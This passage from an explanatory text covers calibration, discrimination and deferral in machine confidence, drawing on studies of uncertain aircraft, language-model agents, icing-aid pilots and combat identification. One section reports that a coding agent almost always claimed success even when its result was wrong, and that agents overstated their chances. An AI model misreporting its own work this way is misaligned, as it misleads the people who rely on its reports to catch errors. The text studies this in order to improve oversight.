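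(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225.

Zero is the best possible value of both measures, but neither is enough alone. An aircraft that gave 60 per cent confidence to all ten contacts would have a calibration error of zero, because six of its ten labels are right, but the officer could not tell which labels to check. Engineers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use all three measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

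| Confidence given to the two groups | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A badly calibrated figure can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one that does not discriminate. Rescaling 90 and 60 per cent to 80 and 40 removes the calibration error but leaves discrimination unchanged. The officer with an even chance of finishing a takeover, who steps in below 75 per cent, takes over the five weaker labels with either pair of figures, for an expected gain of 87.5 on the earlier scale. If every label instead carried the perfectly calibrated figure of 60 per cent, the officer would take over all ten, for an expected gain of only 75.

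### An aircraft that simulates its own mission

*Competency self-assessment* uses simulated runs of a task (roll-outs) to estimate whether a machine can achieve the goals its supervisor has set. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) divide the problem into five factors: the likely outcomes, the quality of the planning software, how well the machine's model fits the world, how well its objectives fit the user's intent, and its past record. They give working calculations for only the first two.

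Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, applied this approach to a small uncrewed aircraft, using a method called *generalized outcome assessment*. The supervisor chooses an outcome, such as the number of targets visited, and sets a minimum, *z*\*. The computer simulates the mission many times and finds the share of runs, *p*(*z*), that end with each result *z*. It then adds up how far the runs reach or exceed the minimum, *U*, and how far they fall short, *L*:

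*U* = Σ (*z* − *z*\* + 1) *p*(*z*), over results that meet the minimum,

*L* = Σ (*z*\* − *z*) *p*(*z*), over results that miss it.

The score is (*U* − *L*)/(*U* + *L*), which runs from −1 to 1. The aircraft would report it to the supervisor as a phrase, from "very bad" for −0.5 or less to "very good" for more than 0.5.

This score gives more weight to bigger failures, so it is not the chance of success. Suppose the supervisor wants at least three targets visited, and in ten simulated runs the aircraft visits four targets once, three targets five times, two targets three times and one target once. Then *U* is 0.7, *L* is 0.5 and the score is 0.17, or "fair". If the four unsuccessful runs had instead visited no targets, *L* would be 1.2 and the score −0.26, or "bad". The chance of success is 60 per cent in both cases. The weighting makes sense for a supervisor who would settle for two targets,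 but one who needs all three should ask for the chance of success as well.

In the tests, a simulated fixed-wing aircraft had one minute to visit as many of six targets as it could. It planned its route with a neural network that had learned the aircraft's motion from 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control inputs. Conlon and colleagues ran the mission 25 times in calm air and 25 times in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second.

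| Result | Calm | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Average battery left | 52% | 27% |
| Average time to first target | 17 s (standard deviation 4 s) | 16 s (standard deviation 8 s) |
| Targets visited | almost always 3 | 0 to 4, average 2.5 |
| Report on "at least 40% battery left" | very good | very bad |
| Report on "at least 3 targets" | very good | even chance |

The scores moved in the right direction, and they reflected variation between runs that the averages did not show. The wind barely changed the average time to the first target but doubled its spread, because it sometimes carried the aircraft there faster and sometimes delayed it until the last few seconds. With only 25 runs, though, an estimated 60 per cent chance of success has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

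Simulating the 25 runs took an average of 46.7 seconds on a laptop, and analysing them took about half a millisecond. That would use up most of the watch officer's minute. If this time grew in proportion to mission length, assessing an hour's flight would take about 47 minutes on the same laptop, although a faster computer or parallel processing would shorten this.

Conlon and colleagues did not compare the scores with the results of separate missions, in simulation or in the air. The study therefore shows that the method responds to a known wind, but not how often missions rated "very good" succeed. The score also depends on an accurate forecast. If the aircraft simulates calm air and then meets a strong wind, it will have reported high confidence in a mission it is likely to fail.

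### Agents built on language models

Many recent tests of machine confidence use *agents* built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These agents carry out tasks over many steps by writing code, searching for information or operating other software. Computers can check many of the results automatically, so it is easy to compare an agent's confidence with its success. The tasks are office work rather than naval operations, but like an uncrewed aircraft, the agents have to judge a whole sequence of their own actions.

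In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then inspected the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
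| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates barely separated good code from bad. Estimates made partway through the work were no better at warning of failure, because confidence usually fell as the work went on, whether or not the attempt was going to succeed. Agreement between the models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before starting, all three predicted the same result on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

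Kaddour and colleagues then told the inspecting agents to look for bugs, which lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, so the instruction didn't help distinguish them. Ordinary statistical rescaling lowered GPT's calibration error to 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad code, which is what a supervisor needs, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

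An agent may also get feedback on only some of its errors. The coding agent in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) used business-management software and almost always reported success, even when the result was wrong. The software returned an error message for a misspelt field name but usually accepted an action that broke company policy.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on customer-service tasks and general research tasks. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where it fell for some of the latest models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models had better Brier scores than a human tester on multiple-choice questions, though newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language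 Models* (2026) reports that the 11 models it covers were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest. A system that hands over decisions below a fixed confidence threshold would therefore send people too many easy cases and too few hard ones.

### Repeated runs as a guide to reliability

An engineer can run an agent several times on the same task and see whether it does the same thing, instead of asking it how confident it is. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), six models attempted 19 tasks repeatedly. They were right 90 per cent of the time when their runs used similar sequences of tools, and 61 per cent when the sequences varied more.

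Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compared how well agreement between runs and stated confidence predict failure. On 100 questions that required searching several documents, agreement had a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.74 across three models, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55. Agreement did better partly because it identifies hard questions, but in a set of 200 questions it still predicted errors in three of four models after Mehta controlled for difficulty.

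*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. The study ran three newer models ten times on each task in simulated household, app and shopping environments. Stated confidence had an average discrimination of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the best existing measure of agreement and 0.81 for the paper's new one. The new measure identifies points where different runs reached the same situation and checks whether the agent then took the same action, so a harmless detour earlier in a run doesn't count as disagreement. It worked less well on the shopping tasks, possibly because failed runs there can follow nearly the same steps as successful ones.

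Repeated runs therefore seem to be a better guide than stated confidence in some tasks, but the advantage depends on the model and on what counts as agreement. They also cannot reveal an error that the agent makes every time. In Mehta's tests, such errors made up 61 per cent of the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model, but only 25 per cent of those of Llama 3.1, which was less consistent. Repetition may become less useful as models become more consistent. Rerunning a contact classifier that always computes the same output from the same track would add no information, and an aircraft cannot fly a real interception ten times to compare the results.

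Two other methods do not require repetition. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple statistical models to predict success from an agent's internal activity. One of their two methods had the best discrimination in each of nine combinations of model and task. For one model working in a command-line environment, discrimination was 0.81, compared with 0.63 for a figure based on the model's output probabilities. Both methods require access to the model's internals, and the tests used the same kinds of task as the training.

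Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained a small agent by rewarding it for stating a confidence close to the eventual result. In a simulated household, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7 per cent of its steps belonged to successful attempts, and its average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. The agent also learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although a second environment showed some sign of improvement. Such confidence figures may therefore help a crew assign tasks before a mission but do little to show when an attempt has started to go wrong.

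### Passing hard cases to a person

A machine that can rank its own decisions can pass the doubtful ones to a person. The simplest *deferral rule* is a fixed confidence threshold, such as the 70 per cent one described earlier, which ignores whether the person would do any better. In *learned deferral*, a program studies past cases for which it has the machine's answer, a person's answer and the truth, and learns which of the two is more likely to be right on each kind of case. If *q*(*x*) is the machine's chance of being right on contact *x* and *r*(*x*) is the person's, the machine should pass the contact on when

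*r*(*x*) − *q*(*x*) > *h*/(*tC*).

This is the same takeover rule, but the machine applies it, and the machine's and the officer's chances of being right vary with the contact. It can lead to different choices from a confidence threshold. For example, the machine should hand the officer a contact that it labels with 80 per cent confidence if the officer has the civil flight schedule and would be right 95 per cent of the time. It should keep a contact that it labels with 60 per cent confidence if the officer would be guessing.

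The rule depends on a good estimate of how often the person is right. Suppose a machine labels 70 per cent of small boats correctly and learned to defer from the records of experts who labelled 90 per cent correctly. It will pass small boats to whoever is on watch. If the officer on watch is new and labels only 60 per cent correctly, each deferral lowers the chance of a correct label by 10 percentage points. The same officer's accuracy, *r*, may also fall at the end of a long watch or when too many cases arrive at once, and it is likely to be lower than usual on the hard cases that the machine defers.

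In Mehta's tests, when agents answered only if three runs agreed, three of the four models were right on 87 to 88 per cent of the questions they answered, compared with 74 to 82 per cent for single runs on all questions. But they left 38 to 46 per cent of the questions unanswered. The published figures imply that a majority vote among the three runs would have been right on about 62 to 73 per cent of those. Handing these questions to a person would improve the team's accuracy only if the person could do better than that on the questions that were hardest for the machines. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one percentage point, because its runs often agreed on wrong answers.

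Machines that receive work from other machines depend on them in a similar way. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained language-model agents to attach a probability to each result they passed on. They then trained the receiving agent on real reports from its partner, including uncertain and wrong ones, and the pair became more accurate. A new partner would presumably require new training, or at least new tests.

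### Loss of calibration in untrained situations

All these scores describe the cases in the test, but a crew most needs a warning in situations the test did not cover. Researchers often imitate such situations by adding increasingly severe noise, blur or fog to images, which should lower accuracy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, shows that calibration error rises with severity across several datasets and methods of estimating uncertainty, so confidence does not fall in step with accuracy. One likely reason is that the damage distorts the confidence estimate as well as the predicted label.

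*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models that classify satellite images, which is closer to the watch officer's problem. Temperature scaling and ensembles both left large calibration errors when cloud covered the scene. On clear images, the more accurate models also tended to be better at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones. Under cloud and sensor noise, this relationship no longer held and sometimes reversed, so a buyer who picked the most accurate model could get one whose confidence was among the least useful.

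Ensembles have done better elsewhere. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study in which ensembles stayed calibrated under shifts where rescaling fell short. The difference may come from the type of shift, since something that no member of an ensemble can detect would not make the members disagree.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule that calibration gets worse as images degrade. The newer image models it tested were underconfident on ordinary images, and their calibration error fell as the images got worse. But calibration error can fall even when a model's confidence doesn't respond to the worse images. Suppose a model gives 70 per cent confidence when it is right 85 per cent of the time, and fog lowers its accuracy to 70 per cent. Its calibration error falls to zero,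 although its confidence hasn't changed. If thicker fog lowered its accuracy to 50 per cent and its confidence stayed the same, the model would be overconfident. Still, a model that starts out underconfident has some margin before it becomes overconfident, and the newer models also stayed fairly well calibrated on a set of especially difficult images.

Better training can reduce the problem. The method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had lower calibration error than most rival methods at every level of image damage. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a language model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, which improved but did not perfect its calibration on unfamiliar sets of questions. In *Binary Agreement*, a method based on agreement between a model's answers had a calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for the model's own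 output probabilities. In each case, however, the researchers chose how the test conditions changed and knew the right answers, and an enemy's new decoy may look quite different from image damage or a change of language.

A new machine can also fall outside what its monitoring software was trained on. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested a program that predicts from the early steps of a coding task whether an agent will succeed, using agents that were not part of its training. Its calibration was similar for most of them, but one type of prediction was consistently off by about 14 percentage points for one agent and 11 for another. An average over all the agents would have hidden these errors, so a navy that updates its aircraft's software should test the monitor again on the new version.

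Another approach is to check whether the machine's model of the world still matches what it observes. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) adds a fast statistical test that compares a robot's observations with its predictions. When they differ too much, the robot runs new simulations and updates its confidence, so it doesn't have to run the slow simulations all the time. The researchers have since tried the method on a live ground vehicle as well as in simulation. An uncrewed aircraft whose model assumed calm air could use such a test to detect that it was drifting. But a fixed-wing aircraft, unlike a ground robot, can't stop while it reassesses. The new simulations will also be wrong if they use the same faulty model, and the test would miss a false track that moves exactly as a real missile would.

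In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second model to correct a robot's first assessment of itself. In a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, the second model calibrated the assessment as well as standard rescaling did. Unlike rescaling, it also greatly improved discrimination when the first assessment was poor. But it needs examples of success and failure to learn from, which are scarce in new conditions.

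A crew can collect a few such examples by checking the aircraft's labels on ships and airliners whose identity it already knows. If labels at 90 per cent confidence are calibrated, the chance of three or more errors in five independent contacts is less than 1 per cent. Over the strait in the earlier example, where only one such label in five was right, the chance would be about 94 per cent, so five contacts would usually be enough to reveal the problem. They would rarely reveal a smaller drop in accuracy, such as from 90 to 80 per cent. The check also covers only the kinds of contact that the crew can identify, so good results on airliners don't show that the aircraft will label a missile correctly.

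## Experiments on showing people the machine's confidence

Even if the aircraft is well calibrated, so that the labels it gives at 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten, the watch officer may ignore the figure, misread it or trust it too much. To measure this, researchers show some people the machine's confidence and others a single overall figure or nothing at all, and compare their decisions. The results are most useful for a real crew when the participants are trained operators doing something like their own work and the displayed confidence is about as accurate as a real machine's, but few experiments come close to meeting these conditions.

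### Pilots with an aid that detects ice

The best-known experiments are about ice on aircraft. Ice on the wings can cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Ice on the tailplane, the small wing at the back, can cause a different stall, in which the nose drops and the pilot has to pull it up. A pilot who confuses the two can make the stall worse. In a survey by Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), 93 per cent of the 386 regional airline pilots who responded said they relied mainly on looking for ice, although pilots cannot always see the tailplane.

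Sarter and Schroeder's NASA-funded project designed an aid that used a neural network to work out where ice had formed on an aircraft. Their 2001 paper, *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared two ways of presenting the aid's output. A *status display* showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot, while a *command display* recommended the response. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Nine pilots used each display, and nine had no aid. Sixteen of the approaches had ice on the wings or the tailplane, and four had none. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time.

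Both displays helped when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Bragg and colleagues give some of the stall rates, without separating the two displays: 30 per cent with no aid, 18 per cent with correct information and 89 per cent with wrong information. If those rates applied to all icing approaches, pilots using an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would stall on about 39 per cent of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), compared with 30 per cent without it. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the stall rate with no aid.

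Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where an immediate response may be worth the risk of a wrong one. A status display for the watch officer might show "descending, no transponder signal", while a command display would show "engage". Working out the response from the status takes some of the officer's minute but also gives the officer a chance to notice that the advice doesn't fit.

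In the next experiment, reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) looked for a way to keep the benefit of correct advice while reducing the harm from wrong advice. They reasoned that pilots who know only an aid's overall reliability cannot tell when to follow it. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its ability to do the task.

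The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, the other pilots were told only that the aid was 70 per cent reliable, while the updated display showed confidence for the current approach and the previous four. Price reports that pilots with only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task and followed wrong advice more often, particularly when they were busy.

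The reversals may be the most important result, because they suggest that the display kept pilots open to other evidence after they had acted. In an iced aircraft, that evidence comes within seconds, because the wrong response makes the aircraft handle worse. A watch officer who has fired on an airliner cannot reverse the decision, so to help, the display would have to change the officer's first response, which is harder.

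McGuirl and Sarter defined confidence as the system's accurate prediction of its own accuracy, so their experiment shows what pilots can do with an accurate confidence figure. A machine that was 90 per cent confident over the strait, where it was usually wrong, might have made the pilots perform worse. The stall rates from the earlier study roughly indicate how much a perfect figure could help. If pilots followed the aid only when it was right, and otherwise flew as well as pilots with no aid, they would stall on about 22 per cent of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 30) instead of 39 per cent.

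It is less clear whether the display took attention away from other work. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and both groups missed every one. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price objects that a test everybody fails cannot show a difference between the groups. That seems right, so the attention part of *h*, the loss from taking over, remains unmeasured.

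### What "unknown" means to a soldier

*Combat identification* means telling friends from enemies and civilians before shooting. One device for this uses a laser on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. If the transponder responds to the laser, the device reports a friend. Otherwise it reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

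Soldiers have to work out for themselves how likely an "unknown" person is to be an enemy. Leaving civilians aside, suppose a share *e* of the people a soldier aims at are enemies, and a share *b* of friends have transponders that don't answer. Then

P(enemy | "unknown") = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

If half the people a soldier meets are enemies and a quarter of friendly transponders fail, 80 per cent of "unknown" replies come from enemies. If only a fifth are enemies, the share drops to 50 per cent with the same device. Civilians carry no transponder, so each one the soldier meets lowers that share further. A label giving the device's "reliability" would therefore be correct only for the place where someone measured it.

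Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people made better use of the aid's "unknown" response when they knew how reliable it was. Participants decided whether to shoot figures in a first-person simulation built on a video game. The researchers compared participants' willingness to shoot with that of an ideal observer who took into account the aid's reliability and the consequences of each error. Participants who had to estimate the reliability from experience found this difficult, and those who were told the true figure relied on the aid more appropriately.

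The study also found that people trusted an aid they believed to be reliable and relied on an aid they trusted, but their belief about its reliability was only weakly related to how much they relied on it. An officer who knows that the aircraft is right 80 per cent of the time may still rely on it too much or too little.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, varied how the aid showed its reliability. It appeared either as a proportion, like a slice of a pie chart, or as a graphic that broke up as reliability fell. The graphic was either part of the symbol for the target's identity or separate from it. Participants told friends from enemies better with the graphic that broke up, and their reliance on the aid was closer to the ideal when one symbol showed both identity and reliability. A likely reason is that people cannot read the identity on a combined symbol without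 also seeing how doubtful it is.

People who know about an aid's faults do not always correct for them. Hollands also worked on an automatic detector that marks possible targets. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands said that participants who knew which way the detector was biased were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. Participants still found targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased.

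### Numbers, faces, labels and words

Price ran one of the few experiments that compared several ways of showing an aid's confidence with not showing it, and found no difference between them. One hundred people, most of whom had never bought health insurance, chose prescription drug plans with a computer aid that recommended one. Four groups saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart, a good-or-bad category or a facial expression, and a fifth was not shown it. Participants could agree with the recommendation, disagree, or check further before deciding.

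Four groups saw the aid's stated confidence, which was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. In some trials this figure was accurate, so recommendations shown with 25 per cent confidence were right a quarter of the time. In others, the aid was right 67 per cent of the time whatever confidence it displayed.

| Stated confidence | Accurate figure: aid right | Accurate figure: person right | Meaningless figure: aid right | Meaningless figure: person right |
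|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 59% | 67% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| 75% | 75% | 81% | 67% | 80% |

Participants who saw accurate confidence figures agreed with the aid more as its confidence rose, but the group with no display showed a similar pattern. With an accurate aid, people without a display were right in 69 per cent of trials, compared with an average of 71 per cent for people who could see the confidence. When the figure was meaningless, people without a display were right 80 per cent of the time and people with one about 78 per cent. The participants seem to have judged each recommendation from the details of the plans and paid little attention to the confidence.

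Price distinguishes tasks that are hard because information is missing from tasks that are hard because there is too much to process. A confidence figure can help with missing information, such as ice on a tailplane the pilot cannot see. In Price's study, the drug plans were all on the screen, so the figure added to what participants had to read. This would explain why the icing display worked and Price's did not, although the participants, the stakes and the quality of the displays also differed. By this reasoning, confidence should help a watch officer more with a contact over the horizon than with one the officer can examine through binoculars.

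Price describes an experiment by Spain and Bliss that supports this. Participants searched for targets in images with an aid that showed its confidence as a coloured bar with a number. When the images were poor, people followed the aid if its confidence was high and used their own judgement if it was low. They also trusted the aid more when the instructions called it an expert, although it performed the same. The stated confidence always matched the aid's real reliability, so the study did not test whether people would notice a misleading confidence figure.

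Colour can also mislead by itself. Price points out that red marked the likely presence of a target in that experiment, but would suggest the wrong thing in a task where finding something is good news. On the warship, red could mean "hostile" or "low confidence", so a contact identified as hostile with high confidence would be red under one code and green under the other.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025), a military study, simulated a battle in which software identified targets on a map, and compared two ways of showing the software's confidence in those identifications. It reports that users had the best situation awareness with labels that were always visible. The alternative was a dot that showed the probability only when the user moved the cursor over it, so users could miss the probability. The sample was small, and the scenario paused at decision points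 while the researchers questioned the users. A real watch does not pause, and always-visible labels on 60 contacts could clutter the screen, which this test would not reveal.

Machines built on language models usually express confidence in words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers to test questions were to be right. With the model's ordinary explanations, people overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The questions were quiz-like, and participants had plenty of time and nothing at stake. Still, the effect of length is a reason to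 keep an aircraft's reports short, since a fluent paragraph about a spoofed track could persuade a crew more than the word "hostile" would.

### Graded alarms

A display of confidence works only if the officer looks at it. A *graded alarm*, also called a likelihood alarm, gets the officer's attention and shows how serious the doubt is, for example with amber for possible errors and red for probable ones. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested these alarms with people who did a tracking task while judging whether sets of numbers came from a signal or from noise. The alarm's colour or spoken message showed how likely a signal was. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their load. The experiment used an abstract laboratory task and a simulated monitoring system.

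The earlier example shows what grading an alert can add. The single alert fired on 670 of 10,000 decisions, and only 180 of those 670 were wrong. A graded version could have a red alarm that catches 60 per cent of the 200 errors and fires on 1 per cent of good decisions, and an amber alarm that catches another 30 per cent of the errors and fires on another 4 per cent of good decisions.

| Alarm | Wrong decisions | Good decisions | Share that are true |
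|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 120 | 98 | 55% |
| Amber | 60 | 392 | 13% |
| Both as one ungraded alarm | 180 | 490 | 27% |

An officer who is right 85 per cent of the time and has an even chance of finishing would gain about 625 on the earlier scale by responding to every ungraded alarm. Responding only to red alarms would raise the gain to about 3,275, because taking over on amber alarms loses more than it gains.

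A single alarm with a higher threshold would work just as well for this officer. Grading is useful when the same alarm serves people in different positions. An officer who is right 95 per cent of the time and is certain to finish should respond to amber as well. The same person might respond to amber on a quiet night and ignore it when six contacts are closing. But grading only works if the officer has learned what the colours mean in practice, which could take years with a rarely used system.

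### Cues when trust seems misplaced

A machine can also stay quiet until the person appears to trust it too much or too little. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes such a method, developed by Okamura and Yamada (2020). In the notation of the takeover rule, a person trusts the machine too much when they think it is more likely to be right than they are, although *r* is greater than *q*. They trust it too little when the reverse is true. The software infers what the person thinks, for example from whether they leave the task to the machine. If the choice looks wrong, it gives a *trust calibration cue*, a signal to reconsider.

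Okamura and Yamada tried four kinds of cue, and all improved trust calibration compared with no cue. Designers may therefore not need perfect wording, as long as the cue comes at the right time and people notice it.

The cue is hard to time, however. Comparing *r* with *q* leaves out the loss from taking over and the chance of finishing. The officer in the earlier example should take over only when *q* is below 0.75, but would receive a cue whenever it was below 0.85. Following a cue when *q* was between those values would lose more than it gained. A better trigger would use the full takeover rule, with *t* falling as the contact approaches. The software also needs a good estimate of *q*, and if it bases that estimate on the machine's own confidence, it will give no cue during any silent failure.

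Taylor's company, SoarTech, tried to apply these ideas to fighter pilots. In a virtual-reality simulation, software flew the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot did other tasks and could take control at any time. The headset showed the software's assessment of its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and how that was changing. It also showed the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds and warned of upcoming hard turns. To avoid relying entirely on the software's self-assessment, SoarTech planned to have a separate program estimate the chance of winning from past results in similar situations.

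Taylor reports early reactions from pilots, without performance figures. The pilots found the offensive-or-defensive indicator useful, and some wanted it only when they were on the defensive, which fits the idea of showing information only when there is a problem. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and the team concluded that the estimate would probably have to combine the software's assessment with an outside one. The software also updated its assessment many times a second, so the designers had to slow the display down to make it readable. The watch officer's display would have the same trade-off, because smoothing out a label that flickers between "hostile" and "airliner" would make it readable but hide one of the best signs that the machine is unsure.

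### The direction of errors, mental load and habit

A crew's reliance on a machine also depends on the kinds of mistakes it makes. Under the earlier theory, false alerts should make people respond less to alerts, and misses should make them check more when there is no alert. But false alerts are usually more noticeable than misses, so they might do more damage simply because people remember them. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of error equally noticeable for 68 participants, who monitored simulated drones with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid.

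Participants responded to alerts more often when the aid tended to miss conflicts, and were more willing to rely on its silence when it tended to give false alarms. Their trust ratings fell by similar amounts for both kinds of error. A questionnaire alone would therefore have shown that people trusted the aid less, but not whether they had stopped responding to alerts or started double-checking for conflicts when it was silent. The aid gave no confidence figures, so the study doesn't show whether displaying them would have reduced either effect.

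*How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how people revise their trust in an AI adviser from one trial to the next. It reports evidence that mental load affects some of the ways they do this but not others. This matters to the watch officer because a display that works in a quiet laboratory may fail when several contacts arrive together.

A US Army experiment found little sign that aviators adjusted to how reliable their automation was. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours did four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling radio messages. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when the computer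 suggested it. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference. There is also reason to expect only a small one, because five minutes may not be enough to tell the two levels apart. If an aviator sees the automation do ten things, an aid that is 70 per cent reliable will make two errors or fewer about 38 per cent of the time, and one that is 90 per cent reliable will make two or more about 26 per cent of the time. Giving the aviators an accurate reliability figure might have helped, but the experiment did not test this.

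Stated trust did not predict how much the aviators used the automation either. They were more likely to accept the computer's suggestions when they reported a higher workload, and they handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other tasks. Ranes and colleagues also found that greater use of the automation was associated with better scores but not with a lower reported workload. One possible explanation is that the aviators kept checking the automation, so it reduced their manual work but added the work of supervising it.

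*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice and reports a similar gap between what people say and what they do. In the one study that deliberately introduced errors and measured behaviour, people's reliance on the advice fell less than their stated trust. In another, telling people that the risks were high changed their stated trust more than their reliance. None of the six used a formal measure of how closely reliance followed the AI's accuracy. Several were about ChatGPT or used simulated decisions with no danger, so they are only indirect evidence about military crews. But they suggest that a navy should record which labels its officers check, as well as asking whether they trust the aircraft.

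### Whether the team beats its better member

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the best-known summary of whether people and AI do better together. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, such as classifying images. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

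The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and newer ones would outperform people on more of the tasks. If the pattern still holds, a loss is now more likely, because a person who overrules a much better machine usually makes the decision worse. The average also includes many online tasks in which the person had no information that the machine lacked. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores could improve people's trust calibration without improving the team's decisions. They suggested that better decisions also require the person to have knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors.

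Aviators in the more recent Army study scored higher when they used the automation more, but no trial tested the automation alone. Fike and colleagues found that researchers measured trust and willingness to adopt an AI more often than they measured how people changed their reliance after errors. In Price's older data, people with the aid were right more often than the aid itself at every level of confidence, but nobody chose plans without it, so they might have done even better by themselves.

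A calculation shows why a team can easily lose its advantage. Suppose the aircraft labels 90 per cent of contacts correctly and the officer alone would label 80 per cent correctly. The aircraft's confidence is accurate, at 97 per cent for four-fifths of the contacts and 62 per cent for the rest. If the officer accepts every confident label and decides the doubtful ones, the team is right 93.6 per cent of the time, better than either alone. If the aircraft instead showed 90 per cent for every contact, the officer could not pick out the doubtful ones and would do best to accept them all.

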